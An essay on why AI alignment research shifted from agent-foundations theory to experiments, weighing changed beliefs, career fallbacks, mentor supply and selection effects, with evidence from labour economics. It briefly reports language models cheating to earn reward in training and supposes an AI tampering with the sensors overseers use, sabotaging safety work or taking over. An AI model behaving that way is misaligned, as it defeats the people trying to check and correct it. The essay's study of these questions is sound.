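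Paul Christiano, who had already written several papers on agent foundations, argued in 2016 that alignment researchers should plan for "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI that people could build without any new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10% and thought it would pose a serious problem, because developers could train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, but had no way to train it to pursue what its owners wanted.

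Even a 10% chance may be enough to organise a field around. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and he thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic. If a researcher gives early arrival a 20% chance, for example, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early case accounts for 71% of her work's expected value. She could therefore spend most of her time on neural networks even if she thinks AI will probably need new ideas.

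Christiano also thought that researchers lost little by starting before they knew the details of the design. If the most likely design has probability p, they can assume it will be used and be right with probability p. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make them at most 1/p times as productive, or at most four times if p is one in four.

None of this required experiments. In 2016 nobody could write code for the solutions Christiano had in mind, and he thought people needed better ideas before they would know which experiments to run. Ngo points out that "prosaic AI alignment" is ambiguous. Christiano seems to have meant the alignment of prosaic AI, but readers could easily take it to mean aligning AI by prosaic methods.

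The case for experiments in alignment research emerged once there were AI systems worth experimenting on. Anthropic's first paper, published in 2021 and quoted at length by Ngo, described most alignment research as narrow or speculative. It argued that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". The old excuse had been that no general, highly capable AI existed to study, but large language models had removed it.

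Christiano also argued in 2018 that AI would improve gradually, and Ngo thinks he was right. If each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, lessons from one are more likely to hold for the next, and developers have a chance to correct their mistakes. Supporters of experiments add that deep learning has advanced mostly through trial and error, so they expect alignment to advance the same way. Short timelines also weaken the case for theory, which is slow to mature.

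*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, suggests why so many people changed their minds only recently. It says that a new framework rarely displaces an old one until an experiment can tell them apart, as the Michelson–Morley experiment did for Newton's and Einstein's accounts of space and time. Alignment theorists had long predicted that AI agents would have goals that were hard to foresee and would find unexpected ways to pursue them. Strong evidence came only with recent language models, some of which cheated to earn reward in training. This is a good reason to run experiments, but it also counts in favour of the theorists who made the predictions.

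Most of the field's growth came after 2020, which is consistent with a change in beliefs about which research matters. However, the success of language models both strengthened the new beliefs and created well-paid jobs for people who could train such models, so machine-learning skills became a better career fallback over the same period.

### People who changed course with little to gain

A change of belief is easier to identify when the new direction didn't improve people's fallback jobs. MIRI is the clearest example. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI began focusing on agent foundations in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it mainly pursued a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects, and in 2024 it made policy and communications its priority.

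When MIRI moved toward engineering, it kept this research private by default because it feared speeding up AI. Its engineers could still improve their programming, but they had little to show another employer. If MIRI had made the move to protect its staff's outside options, it would have let them publish.

MIRI attributed its 2024 change to a shift in beliefs. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI research. By December, MIRI (2024) thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended that research. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the senior figures who had sponsored the agent foundations team, no longer expected its kind of work to produce significant results soon enough.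 The team had left at the end of June.

The decision by MIRI's leaders to abandon their own agenda and campaign for a halt to AI research is good evidence that people will change course because of what they believe, since campaigning teaches no machine learning and is unlikely to impress an AI company. It is weak evidence about the shift to experiments, because MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about alignment research in general and did not take up experiments.

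In this case, a few leaders changed their minds about which research mattered, and other people lost their jobs as a result. One of them went back to theory without having secured any funding for it (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). The field became slightly more experimental without any theorist being persuaded.

Not everyone at MIRI concluded that the theory had been a mistake. During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that, in their personal opinion, the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Someone can think this and still believe that too little time remains for more work of this kind.

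Christiano moved in the other direction, leaving OpenAI for theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center. He later worked in government and has recently returned to spending more time on theory. Jacob Hilton, who worked on language models at OpenAI, also left for the same small organisation. A commenter on Ngo's essay cited the two as evidence that safety researchers at AI companies were not just looking for prestige. Ngo replied that after a few years at such a company, people have already gained most of what they can from it.

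Both could be right. Christiano and Hilton presumably had excellent fallback jobs by then, so theory was a small risk for them, but they still had to think it worth doing. Christiano, the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, evidently does not think deep learning's success has made theory pointless.

### Why some researchers still want foundations

Ngo has become more enthusiastic about agent foundations, three years after telling most newcomers to put empirical skills first. He thinks Christiano overlooked the possibility that companies may build AI without understanding intelligence, while researchers may still need that understanding to align it. If so, people can infer from deep learning's success what kind of system they must align, but not what they will need to know to align it.

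Defenders of theory also worry that experimental methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and that developers might discover this only when it is too late to try again. If researchers could find principles that hold at any level of capability, they would avoid this problem.

Some people who see current models up close share this worry. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a nonprofit, Sequent, with Timaeus. They believe that "alignment is not on track" and plan to work on a range of under-resourced projects that could give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI.

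Another argument is that companies will work on some safety problems anyway. A model that ignores instructions is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter argued that safety researchers add little by solving such problems early, and should spend the years before AI becomes dangerous on problems that companies find hard to see. The best reply was that even if a company notices a problem and works on it, the world may not agree to wait until it is solved. Extra work on an obvious problem could therefore still matter a great deal.

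The most detailed defence of experiments came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. He thinks Ngo is too confident that he can recognise progress by argument alone. Marks thinks practical applications help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones.

Marks also defends trying simple methods first. Christiano and others worked on learning from human ratings partly as a step toward debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Ngo complains that the move to debate mostly never happened. Marks replies that without earlier research on ratings alone, nobody could tell whether an apparent improvement from debate came from the arguing or just from the ratings.

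Theorists can prove correct theorems about a model of agency that describes no real agent, and nothing in the proofs will reveal the mistake. People and current AI systems both behave somewhat like agents, so if a theory makes no predictions about either, there is little reason to trust it about superintelligence. This is a strong objection to untested theory, but theorists can answer it by testing their ideas on existing models.

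The deepest disagreement is over whether developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Marks hopes they can, but each generation would have to leave people in control, be capable enough to help and not sabotage the work. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable measure of how close an AI system is to taking over, so the plan could seem to be working until it fails. Nobody yet knows who is right, so a well-informed newcomer could choose either kind of research on its merits.

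### Whether the work matches the beliefs

If changed beliefs explain the shift, the work researchers do should roughly match what they think matters. The overall preference for experiments seems to match what many researchers think, but the amount of work on particular agendas matches less closely.

Interpretability accounts for more conference papers than any other part of AI safety, yet Marks, who has written in defence of practical interpretability research, says many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of shoddy work. Ngo praises the early work of Chris Olah's team but not the typical interpretability paper. Researchers can still believe a field's goal is important when they think many of its papers are weak, but given these doubts, something besides confidence in the agenda is probably keeping interpretability popular.

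Many newcomers may also be acting on somebody else's beliefs. One commenter on Ngo's essay said that Redwood Research began working on AI control for reasons that depended on its own situation and strategy, and thought many junior researchers copied the work without understanding those reasons. The commenter suggested that these juniors should have spent six weeks reading about the reasons before running any experiments. Another participant doubted that the average MATS fellow knows the main arguments about extinction risk well.

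These are impressions, and experienced people in a field often underrate beginners. If these impressions are accurate, the beliefs of a few prominent researchers could have changed what hundreds of people work on. A newcomer who defers to an expert still chooses based on what she believes, but she holds that belief less firmly, so a better fallback might more easily change her choice.

Researchers could agree completely about priorities and still not divide the work to match. Suppose 100 researchers all think ten people should work on agent foundations. Most might reasonably conclude that others have more mathematical talent, and only one might volunteer. A survey of current researchers would then show strong support for a subject that hardly anyone studies. It would also miss the theorists who lost their jobs and left the field.

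### How incentives can shape beliefs

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that belief and self-interest are hard to separate, because people's incentives influence which arguments they find convincing.

Ngo contrasts two ways of choosing research. MIRI's early theorists asked what they would still be unable to solve even if the problem were much simpler, and avoided linking their work directly to its applications. Later researchers more often justified a project by its expected effect on the world. Such effects depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Ngo argues that there are so many possible futures to consider that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the work she already wants to do is the most useful.

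One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a language model search the internet. He remembers John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, presenting it as alignment research, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. It later became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

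Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He writes that the money, prestige and closeness to power that come with important-seeming work were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. These are rewards of the job itself, and he does not mention wanting a fallback in case his safety career failed. His essay is also mainly about safety researchers who ended up advancing AI capabilities, and only partly about experiments replacing theory.

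Several commenters thought he had overstated the role of self-deception. One argued that ordinary disagreement explains more, because alignment is poorly understood and careful people start from very different assumptions. For example, someone who expects AI systems to do 90% of alignment research will worry less about making those systems more capable. She may be wrong, but she can reach that conclusion without an ulterior motive.

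Another commenter, Lukas, said that to show people had rationalised their choices, one would normally have to show that the downsides of their work clearly outweighed the benefits. Ngo agreed that he could not do this, because the comparison depends on the same unobservable alternatives. He instead pointed to signs such as inconsistent arguments and a failure to reconsider after ChatGPT. He proposed treating appeals to hard-to-check alternatives as rationalisation by default, unless the person had shown a lot of integrity. Lukas thought this would rule out too many good plans, since nobody can choose research without guessing at its effects.

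A better test is whether people with different incentives reached the same conclusion. The discussion has evidence on both sides. Yudkowsky, who did not work at an AI company and had little faith in the companies' approach, praised an OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries from human feedback. He liked that the paper measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo called Yudkowsky's approval surprising and useful evidence, and it moved him somewhat toward thinking the research had been a reasonable bet at the time.

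A researcher who was at OpenAI during the WebGPT project also recalled telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was a bad one. This supports Ngo's case, since a colleague could see the flaw at the time, but it also limits the case, because that colleague had much the same incentives and was not persuaded by the argument.

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group ACS, gave the clearest account of how incentives might work. In his view, people don't keep their desires and beliefs apart. Their beliefs gradually change until the better-rewarded choice looks harmless or even helpful, though few would knowingly accept money to do something they thought might kill everyone. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect people from this, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

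At a retreat in early 2023, members of Kulveit's group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. They decided not to publish these ideas and kept working on the theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says the group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding has improved since the start of 2026. He suspects that the other path would have made its members richer and better known.

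Some people resist the incentives. One commenter estimated that they could earn ten times as much in capabilities work but said they would much rather not die. Kulveit replied that he knew perhaps tens of people who could hold to such a view in a healthy way, and that most people find it far easier to follow a policy their incentives support.

### How a sincere belief can hide a hedge

If Kulveit is right, the hedge can influence even researchers who truthfully say they chose experiments because experiments matter more. Suppose the mathematics graduate whose threshold was about $77,000 a year starts out thinking that theory is worth $50,000 a year more than experiments. She chooses experiments to protect her fallback and knows that she is compromising. Two years later, after working among people who argue well for interpretability, she thinks experiments are worth $10,000 a year more than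 theory. She no longer feels any conflict, and if surveyed about why she does the work, she answers honestly without mentioning the fallback.

In this example, her change of mind hides the hedge's role in her choice but does not alter the choice itself. A change of belief can also alter the decision. If the graduate had first valued theory at $90,000 more than experiments, she would have chosen it despite the worse fallback. If the prospect of a good job elsewhere then made her slightly more receptive to the case for experiments, and her estimate fell to $70,000, she would choose experiments. Neither the fallback nor the small change in her opinion would have been enough alone.

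A researcher can change her beliefs and also value the career fallback, even if the fallback did not affect her choice. For example, an engineer whom Anthropic's argument convinced in 2021 might be glad that her work keeps other jobs open. If she would have found the argument just as convincing without those jobs available, she chose the work because of her beliefs. Asking her whether she has a career motive would not reveal this, because she does have one.

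Motivated belief could therefore make the hedge more important than people's stated reasons suggest, but the hedge need not explain every convenient belief. Pay, prestige and the wish to agree with colleagues can all bias a person's judgement in the same direction, even if she never expects to leave the field. A theorist who loves proving theorems also has a motive to believe that the world needs them.

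Incentives also influence beliefs more where the evidence is weak. By 2026, the evidence that companies would build advanced AI out of neural networks was strong enough to persuade people regardless of their incentives. It is still uncertain whether experiments on today's models will help people align far more capable ones, and a graduate who has spent two years on such experiments has a career reason to hope that they will.

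## Scarce theory posts, scarce mentors and selection by early results

A newcomer may end up running experiments because she couldn't find a post in theory, because her mentor works on interpretability, or because she tried theory for three months and got nowhere. She need not have thought about fallback jobs or believed that experiments matter more than theory. Any of these reasons would make the field more experimental even if former theorists and former experimenters could get the same jobs outside it.

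### Job openings

In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 95 open roles in safety, policy and security at three AI companies: 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed another 39 at four nonprofits that mainly run experiments (FAR AI, Apollo Research, Palisade Research and Redwood Research). GovAI, which does governance research, had six openings, and Forethought, which studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI, had two.

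The board's list of employers includes none of the three organisations that McAleese counts under agent foundations. It includes the Alignment Research Center, but with no number beside it. The AI Security Institute has no number either, although it says it is growing rapidly, so a missing number doesn't mean zero.

Many of these openings aren't research jobs. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers three years of postings on the same board, up to March 2026. Of the 645 postings at AI companies, 49% listed information security skills and 37% listed research skills. If the 95 openings follow the same pattern, about 35 of them involve research.

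The board's tags don't separate theory from experiments, but the university postings give a rough upper limit on academic theory jobs. Of the 1,571 postings that listed research skills, 196 came from universities. Excluding the 46 that also listed policy skills leaves 150, or just under 10% of all research postings. Some of the 150 must be experimental, but mathematics departments also fill many posts without advertising them on an AI safety board.

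Zurek found 414 postings that combined research with policy and 362 that combined research with software engineering, so a shortage of posts is a poor explanation for anyone avoiding governance research. But most of the policy jobs are probably applied, and someone who wants to do conceptual work on governance has far fewer employers to choose from.

Permanent jobs are scarce for experimenters too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 600 technical staff in the field a year earlier. Even if many fellows attend more than one programme, most can't expect a permanent safety post soon. Scarcity can therefore push newcomers toward experiments only if theory jobs are even harder to get.

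### Money and places for theory since 2025

The small theory programmes had little money but also few applicants. Dovetail ran a fellowship in agent foundations from late 2024 with a $60,000 grant. Fourteen people applied and three got in, joining a fourth who had worked with the organiser before. The organiser was impressed by the applicants and wished there were more money to give out. But some of those turned away were applying to anything related to AI, and others knew too little mathematics, or so much that the organiser couldn't have helped them.

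A later grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) allowed Dovetail (2025) to plan for about four to six people besides its two leaders, with some fellowships lasting up to a year. The 2026 round was open only to people living in Britain, according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*.

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, started a month-long course in London in April 2026 and accepted 16 of 40 applicants. A prospective applicant asked whether two calculus courses, a probability course and some self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would be enough. An organiser replied that this probably would have been enough for the April group.

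Iliad then expanded quickly, announcing six of these courses for 2026 and five rounds of a longer research fellowship. At 16 to 30 students each, the courses would train 96 to 180 people. The fellowship's autumn round offers $6,000 a month for travel and housing, while MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows a $5,000 stipend plus housing and meals. But people who join Iliad's programs won't necessarily work on agent foundations. Only one of the April course's twenty daily modules had that name, and others covered interpretability and machine-learning engineering.

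The largest sum came from the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with an international group of funders. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, announced 60 awards totalling £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

| Programme | People or projects | Money |
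|---|---|---|
| Dovetail, 2024–25 | 4 fellows | $60,000 in total |
| Dovetail, 2025 round | Group of about 4 to 6 | £36,000 a year each, pro rata |
| Iliad course, April 2026 | 16 students | $5,000 each |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 projects | £27 million in total |

AISI chose areas for the Alignment Project that it thought the field underrated, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* includes information theory, computational complexity and game theory. Ben Van Roy of Stanford received a grant for a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to his department's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees*. The project also funded experiments by two other Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who will test a new training method on real networks.

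Even a third of the £27 million (£9 million, or about $12 million) would be a lot of money for theory. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent roughly that much on all technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

Much of this money went to people who already had jobs. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who won a grant to apply the economics of incentives to AI, are professors with careers outside AI safety. A grant like theirs can pay for students and postdocs, but it doesn't give a newcomer a permanent post. AISI says on the website of *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

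Dovetail and Iliad had few applicants for each place, which suggests that a lack of posts had not kept many people out of theory. Iliad admitted 40% of its first applicants, while many research fellowships admit fewer than 3%, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. The comparison is rough, since famous programmes attract many casual applications and Iliad's course was new.

Low applicant numbers could also mean that people saw no job at the end of a ten-week fellowship and didn't apply. Those people would have wanted a secure safety job, which isn't hedging. The large response to the Alignment Project, which offered up to £1 million, suggests that more people will propose theoretical work when the funding is large, but many of the applicants were academics who had never been choosing between agent foundations and interpretability.

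If theorists are scarce because posts are scarce, new theory posts should produce more theorists even while AI companies keep raising their salaries. But a mathematician who turned down theory because it doesn't lead to other jobs would still have that reason even if Dovetail doubled its number of places, unless the new posts were long or well paid enough to make up for it.

### Mentors and employers

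Newcomers usually learn research by joining a mentor's project, so the mix of mentors limits what they can learn. MATS announced in *Summer 2026* that its largest cohort so far would have 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentoring groups included Anthropic's alignment team, AISI, Redwood Research and the more theoretical Alignment Research Center. If, say, nine in ten mentors at a programme run experiments, about nine in ten fellows will too, whatever they wanted when they applied.

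Many of these mentors work at AI companies, which want to know how their own models behave. Anthropic has its fellows work on some of its highest-priority safety questions. For its fellowship, which began in September 2026, OpenAI said it was "especially interested in work that is empirically grounded". A mathematician who wants to learn from people at these companies will mostly find projects that involve running a model.

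Senior people are scarce in every branch, and 80,000 Hours gives a shortage of managers as the reason technical safety jobs are hard to get. The shortage probably hurts theory more, because so few people can teach it. Dovetail's organiser admitted being unable to keep up with four fellows' separate projects, even after assigning them. All of agent foundations has eight staff, so one overstretched mentor is a noticeable share of the teaching capacity. In experimental work, by contrast, fellows can become mentors within a few years, so an early lead in mentors tends to grow.

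The supply of mentors can explain changes that the career hedge does not. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness at the main machine-learning conferences in 2023, although both teach people to train and test neural networks. The wish for a fallback job is therefore unlikely to explain the shift, but a change in what senior researchers were offering to supervise could.

The two causes are hard to separate over time, because the same companies provide the mentors and many of the fallback jobs. When an AI company grows, it has more safety researchers who can supervise fellows and also hires more ordinary engineers. A better comparison would look at fellows who had offers from both a theorist and an experimenter on the same stipend, because mentor supply can't explain which offer they took.

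### Alice and Bob

In his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment theorist John Wentworth describes how the field could drift toward easier work. He compares most safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, researchers choose problems they can make progress on over those that must be solved for humanity to survive. He assumes this is true and uses the post to explain how it happened.

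Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him.

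Alice could also have kept trying until she burned out, or until her funders noticed that she had produced nothing. In each case, Bob stays in the field and nobody works on Alice's problem. Funders can easily see Bob's results, but it is hard for anyone to measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely. Wentworth accepts that this process would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on.

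His argument concerns easy and hard problems, and he doesn't think only theorists make progress on the hard ones. It explains the move toward experiments only if experiments also produce visible results sooner. Dovetail's account of its first fellowship supports that premise. Fellows spent most of the three months learning the background. They published explanations and two small original results, but no papers. The organiser contrasted this with projects where people can train a small model, run an experiment and analyse it within three months. Such a project often leads to a coherent paper even when the result is disappointing.

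The subject wasn't the only cause of the delay. The organiser thought a more skilled leader might have got results faster, and had also asked the fellows to spend time writing explainers. Funders also don't always cut off theorists who have few results. Dovetail's organiser reported having produced no research result in three years, yet the group later won the larger ARIA grant.

Selection by early results would reduce theory's share even if Alice and Bob had identical fallback jobs. If theorists mostly leave after disappointing results, theory should be more common among people in their first few months than among people with five years' experience. Hedging, by contrast, would already reduce theory's share when people choose their first project.

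Alice's next job is in governance, a move she could make without considering what technology companies pay. Good outside options might even work against the shift at this stage, because Bob's ML skills could bring him an offer from a product team. If enough people like Bob accepted such offers, safety research would lose experimenters.

### How much selection could explain

Selection after entry would have to be extreme to produce a field with as few theorists as McAleese's figures suggest. Suppose equal numbers of people enter theory and experiments each year, and total intake grows 21% a year, the growth rate he gives for technical staff. Suppose also that experimenters never leave and every theorist leaves after one year. Theorists would still make up about 15% of the field, because so many people in it would be recent arrivals.

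Theory's share in McAleese's entries is between 1% and 6%. Fewer people entering theory, combined with later selection, is a much more likely explanation than selection alone. Selection alone could bring the share down to about 4% if every theorist gave up after three months, but some stay for years, and some experimenters leave.

Employers can also select among ideas. Wentworth imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults two respected thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's views imply that racing is incompatible with safety, but Sam can just about justify racing from Paul's views, and so adopts a version of them. The company hires people to work on that strategy, so the number of these jobs grows even though neither thinker has changed his mind and no applicant has thought about a fallback.

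The names in the story make its targets obvious, but Wentworth offers no evidence of what any real executive was thinking. The story is still useful because it shows how one employer's preference could shape the jobs in a whole field. The same reasoning applies to governance theory, since a company would rarely want to fund researchers who conclude that it should stop.

### Flinching from hard problems

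Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation, but that many newcomers also turn away from hard problems almost at once. His example is Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect the failure, learn from it and try again. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on the sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and after a few seconds goes back to something easier.

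In his account, Carol justifies working on an easier problem only after she has chosen it. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that progress on the easier version will help a little, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. He thinks that most often she doesn't consider how to justify her choice, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

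Wentworth blames recruitment. He says student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates who lacked the background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist and give them a community mostly separate from the current field. He praises the conference run by Iliad, an organization that selects its students on estimated mathematical strength.

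A commenter who shared much of his frustration disagreed about the cause. In the commenter's experience, the more common failure was never thinking hard about what would make superintelligent AI go well. Some people were extremely clever and good at hard problems but chose ones that wouldn't help. Recruiting physicists wouldn't fix this, since they can also be drawn to interesting problems that don't matter. The commenter saw AI companies as a bigger cause, because their engineering-heavy safety work attracts people who are good at making quick progress on well-defined tasks.

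Defenders of experiments object to the streetlight comparison. In another online argument, one of them said that the most useful research often starts when someone tries something simple and gets a surprising result. On this view, nobody can tell yet which part of alignment will be hardest, just as a climber can't plan the worst pitch before reaching base camp. The same person thought that experimenters had left some deep questions alone because there were too few experimenters to cover everything.

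Carol's story is also very hard to test. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other researchers' thinking, and he expects them to call his account unfair. He says someone who has flinched will always find a new excuse if argued out of the old one. By that standard, a researcher who has thought carefully and decided to start with the simpler problem looks just like one who has flinched.

Wentworth's idea differs from the hedging explanation in one prediction. If Carol turns away from theory because she has no idea where to begin, she should be just as likely to do so if she is rich or if a bank has promised to hold a job open for her. A mathematician who was hedging would be more willing to work on theory with that promise.

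## How strongly pay and fallback jobs steer scientists in other fields

At the end of 2000, the Canadian government in effect promised new mothers that their employers would hold their jobs open for a year. Economists have used this reform, along with surveys and experiments, to measure how much fallback jobs and pay affect people's careers. None of the measurements comes from AI safety, but they put rough limits on how much a career hedge could have changed the field.

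### A job to return to

Mothers who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take up to a year off and keep their jobs, according to the business school UVA Darden. They could spend part of that year starting a company and return to their old jobs if the company failed. *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu, 2022) compared women who gave birth on either side of the cutoff date. Women close to the cutoff should differ only in their leave, so the reform is the likely cause of any difference in how many started businesses.

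The longer leave raised the share of women who became entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points. They founded incorporated businesses that hired employees, so the increase wasn't just freelance work from home.

In the decision model, the reform improved the fallback after the risky choice without making the choice more appealing. The equivalent in AI safety would be a company that promised an ML job to anyone who first spent a year on agent foundations. If that promise moved 1.9 in every 100 newcomers into agent foundations, AI safety research would still be overwhelmingly experimental. But agent foundations has only 1.3% of technical staff in McAleese's figures, so that shift could eventually more than double its share.

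The effect could be larger in AI safety, because many people who apply to safety programmes have at least considered theory, whereas most new mothers have no plans to start a company. It could also be smaller, because the leave gave Canadian women time as well as security, and some may have needed the time more.

Job security seems to matter to researchers too, but a longer grant may not provide enough of it. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a nationally representative survey to ask academics how a hypothetical grant, with randomly varied features, would change their research. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. People may not act as they said they would, but the answers suggest that a five-year grant might not be enough to bring an untenured mathematician into agent foundations, since she would still need a job when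 it ended.

Career plans can also change quickly. In *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026), barely half of the young American scientists surveyed said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. That drop is more than ten times the Canadian effect, but scientists can say they might leave without doing so. Leaving academia is also a different decision from choosing a subject within it.

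### Students who learned what graduates earn

In an online experiment in May and June 2010, Wiswall and Zafar (2011, *Determinants of College Major Choice*) asked 501 New York University undergraduates what they would expect to earn with a degree in each of four groups of subjects, or with no degree, and how likely each outcome was. The students then saw what Americans with those degrees actually earned and answered again. Many had been badly wrong about these earnings, and on average the students had overestimated the pay of women with economics or business degrees by 31%.

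Before students saw the figures, those who expected to earn 1% more than others in a subject, relative to the humanities, had about 1.6% higher odds of choosing it over the humanities. But when Wiswall and Zafar looked at how each student's own answers changed after seeing the figures, a 1% rise in expected earnings raised the odds by only 0.15%. Comparing different students had exaggerated the influence of pay about tenfold, because students who liked a subject also tended to expect higher pay in it.

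The same mistake would be easy to make about AI safety, because people who enjoy training models tend to have good outside options whether or not they considered those options when choosing their work.

The smaller estimate is too imprecise to distinguish statistically from zero. It rises to 0.275% when Wiswall and Zafar leave out cases where students changed their earnings estimates by more than $50,000, and it is nearly twice as large for first- and second-year students as for the whole group. Neither figure is close to 1.6%.

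These estimates allow a rough calculation for AI safety. Suppose that a safety job pays $200,000 in either branch and that a safety career has a 70% chance of lasting. The fallback pays $300,000 after experiments and $120,000 after theory, as in the earlier example. Experimenters then expect to earn $230,000, which is 31% more than the $176,000 theorists expect. Suppose also that a third of newcomers would choose theory if the fallbacks were equal, which matches the higher of the two rough estimates of agent foundations' share in 2015.

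| How Wiswall and Zafar estimated the response | Rise in odds for 1% higher earnings | Theory's share with unequal fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in each student's answers | 0.15% | 32.4% |
| The same, without the largest revisions | 0.275% | 31.7% |
| Comparison of different students | 1.6% | 24.6% |

Even in the last row, which almost certainly overstates the effect, a quarter of newcomers go into theory. In McAleese's figures for 2025, theorists make up between 1% and 6% of technical staff.

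Averages may understate the appeal of a good fallback, because it protects people from the worst outcomes. The New York students were strongly risk-averse. To someone with about that much risk aversion, the uncertain income from theory in this example would be worth as much as a guaranteed $152,000, and the income from experiments as much as a guaranteed $214,000. This widens the gap from 31% to 41%, but theory's share in the last row falls only to about 22%.

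The better reason to expect more hedging in AI safety is that interpretability and agent foundations are more alike than engineering and history. In Wiswall and Zafar's model, students respond most to pay when they like the subjects about equally, and few of the New York students did. Expected earnings raised the average odds of choosing economics or business over the humanities by only 4%, while tastes accounted for the vast majority of choices. A newcomer to AI safety who likes both research areas about equally could respond to a fallback job much more strongly than the average student responded to pay.

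The model's estimate of taste also includes the difficulty of changing subject partway through a degree, which a graduate who hasn't started either kind of safety research doesn't face. The students reported their new plans minutes after seeing the figures, before they had to act on those plans, although a smaller follow-up survey in 2012 suggested that the effect on their beliefs and plans had lasted.

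### What biologists gave up in order to publish

Scientists sometimes accept lower pay to do research they like. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured this by comparing research job offers made to the same person, using 166 offers to 66 biologists who each had at least two. Most were finishing postdoctoral posts, and the average offer was a little over $60,000 a year. Comparing offers to the same person matters because employers that encourage research also tend to attract better scientists, who can command higher salaries.

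Among offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than those that didn't. The discount disappeared when Stern compared offers across different biologists. Offers that let people continue their earlier projects also paid less, though this result weakened once he accounted for the type of employer. Of the 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 said the best-paid job also gave them the most freedom to choose projects.

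Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers, and more than 90% of them allowed publishing, so the 25% figure depends on at most about a dozen offers that did not. The discount was somewhat smaller, and only marginally significant, when he left out academic jobs.

In a larger survey, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed in how much publishing they allowed. The extra pay scientists wanted for giving up publishing varied widely, and some wanted none. More able scientists tended to want more.

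If the 25% applied to a theorist who could earn $200,000, she would give up $50,000 a year for work she preferred. In the decision model, she would choose theory if two years of experiments raised her fallback only to $180,000, because her threshold would then be about $26,000. She would choose experiments if they raised her fallback to $300,000, which puts the threshold at $77,000. Taste and the hedge are similar in size, so which one decides the choice could easily differ between graduates.

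Publishing can also be a hedge. *The Price of Silence* reports that some scientists valued publications mainly because they help in the job market, and these scientists needed less extra pay to stop publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Stern tried to separate these two motives by adjusting for each job's effect on the biologist's career, but a biologist who accepts less money in order to publish may still be doing so partly to improve her job prospects.

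### Engineering first, theory later

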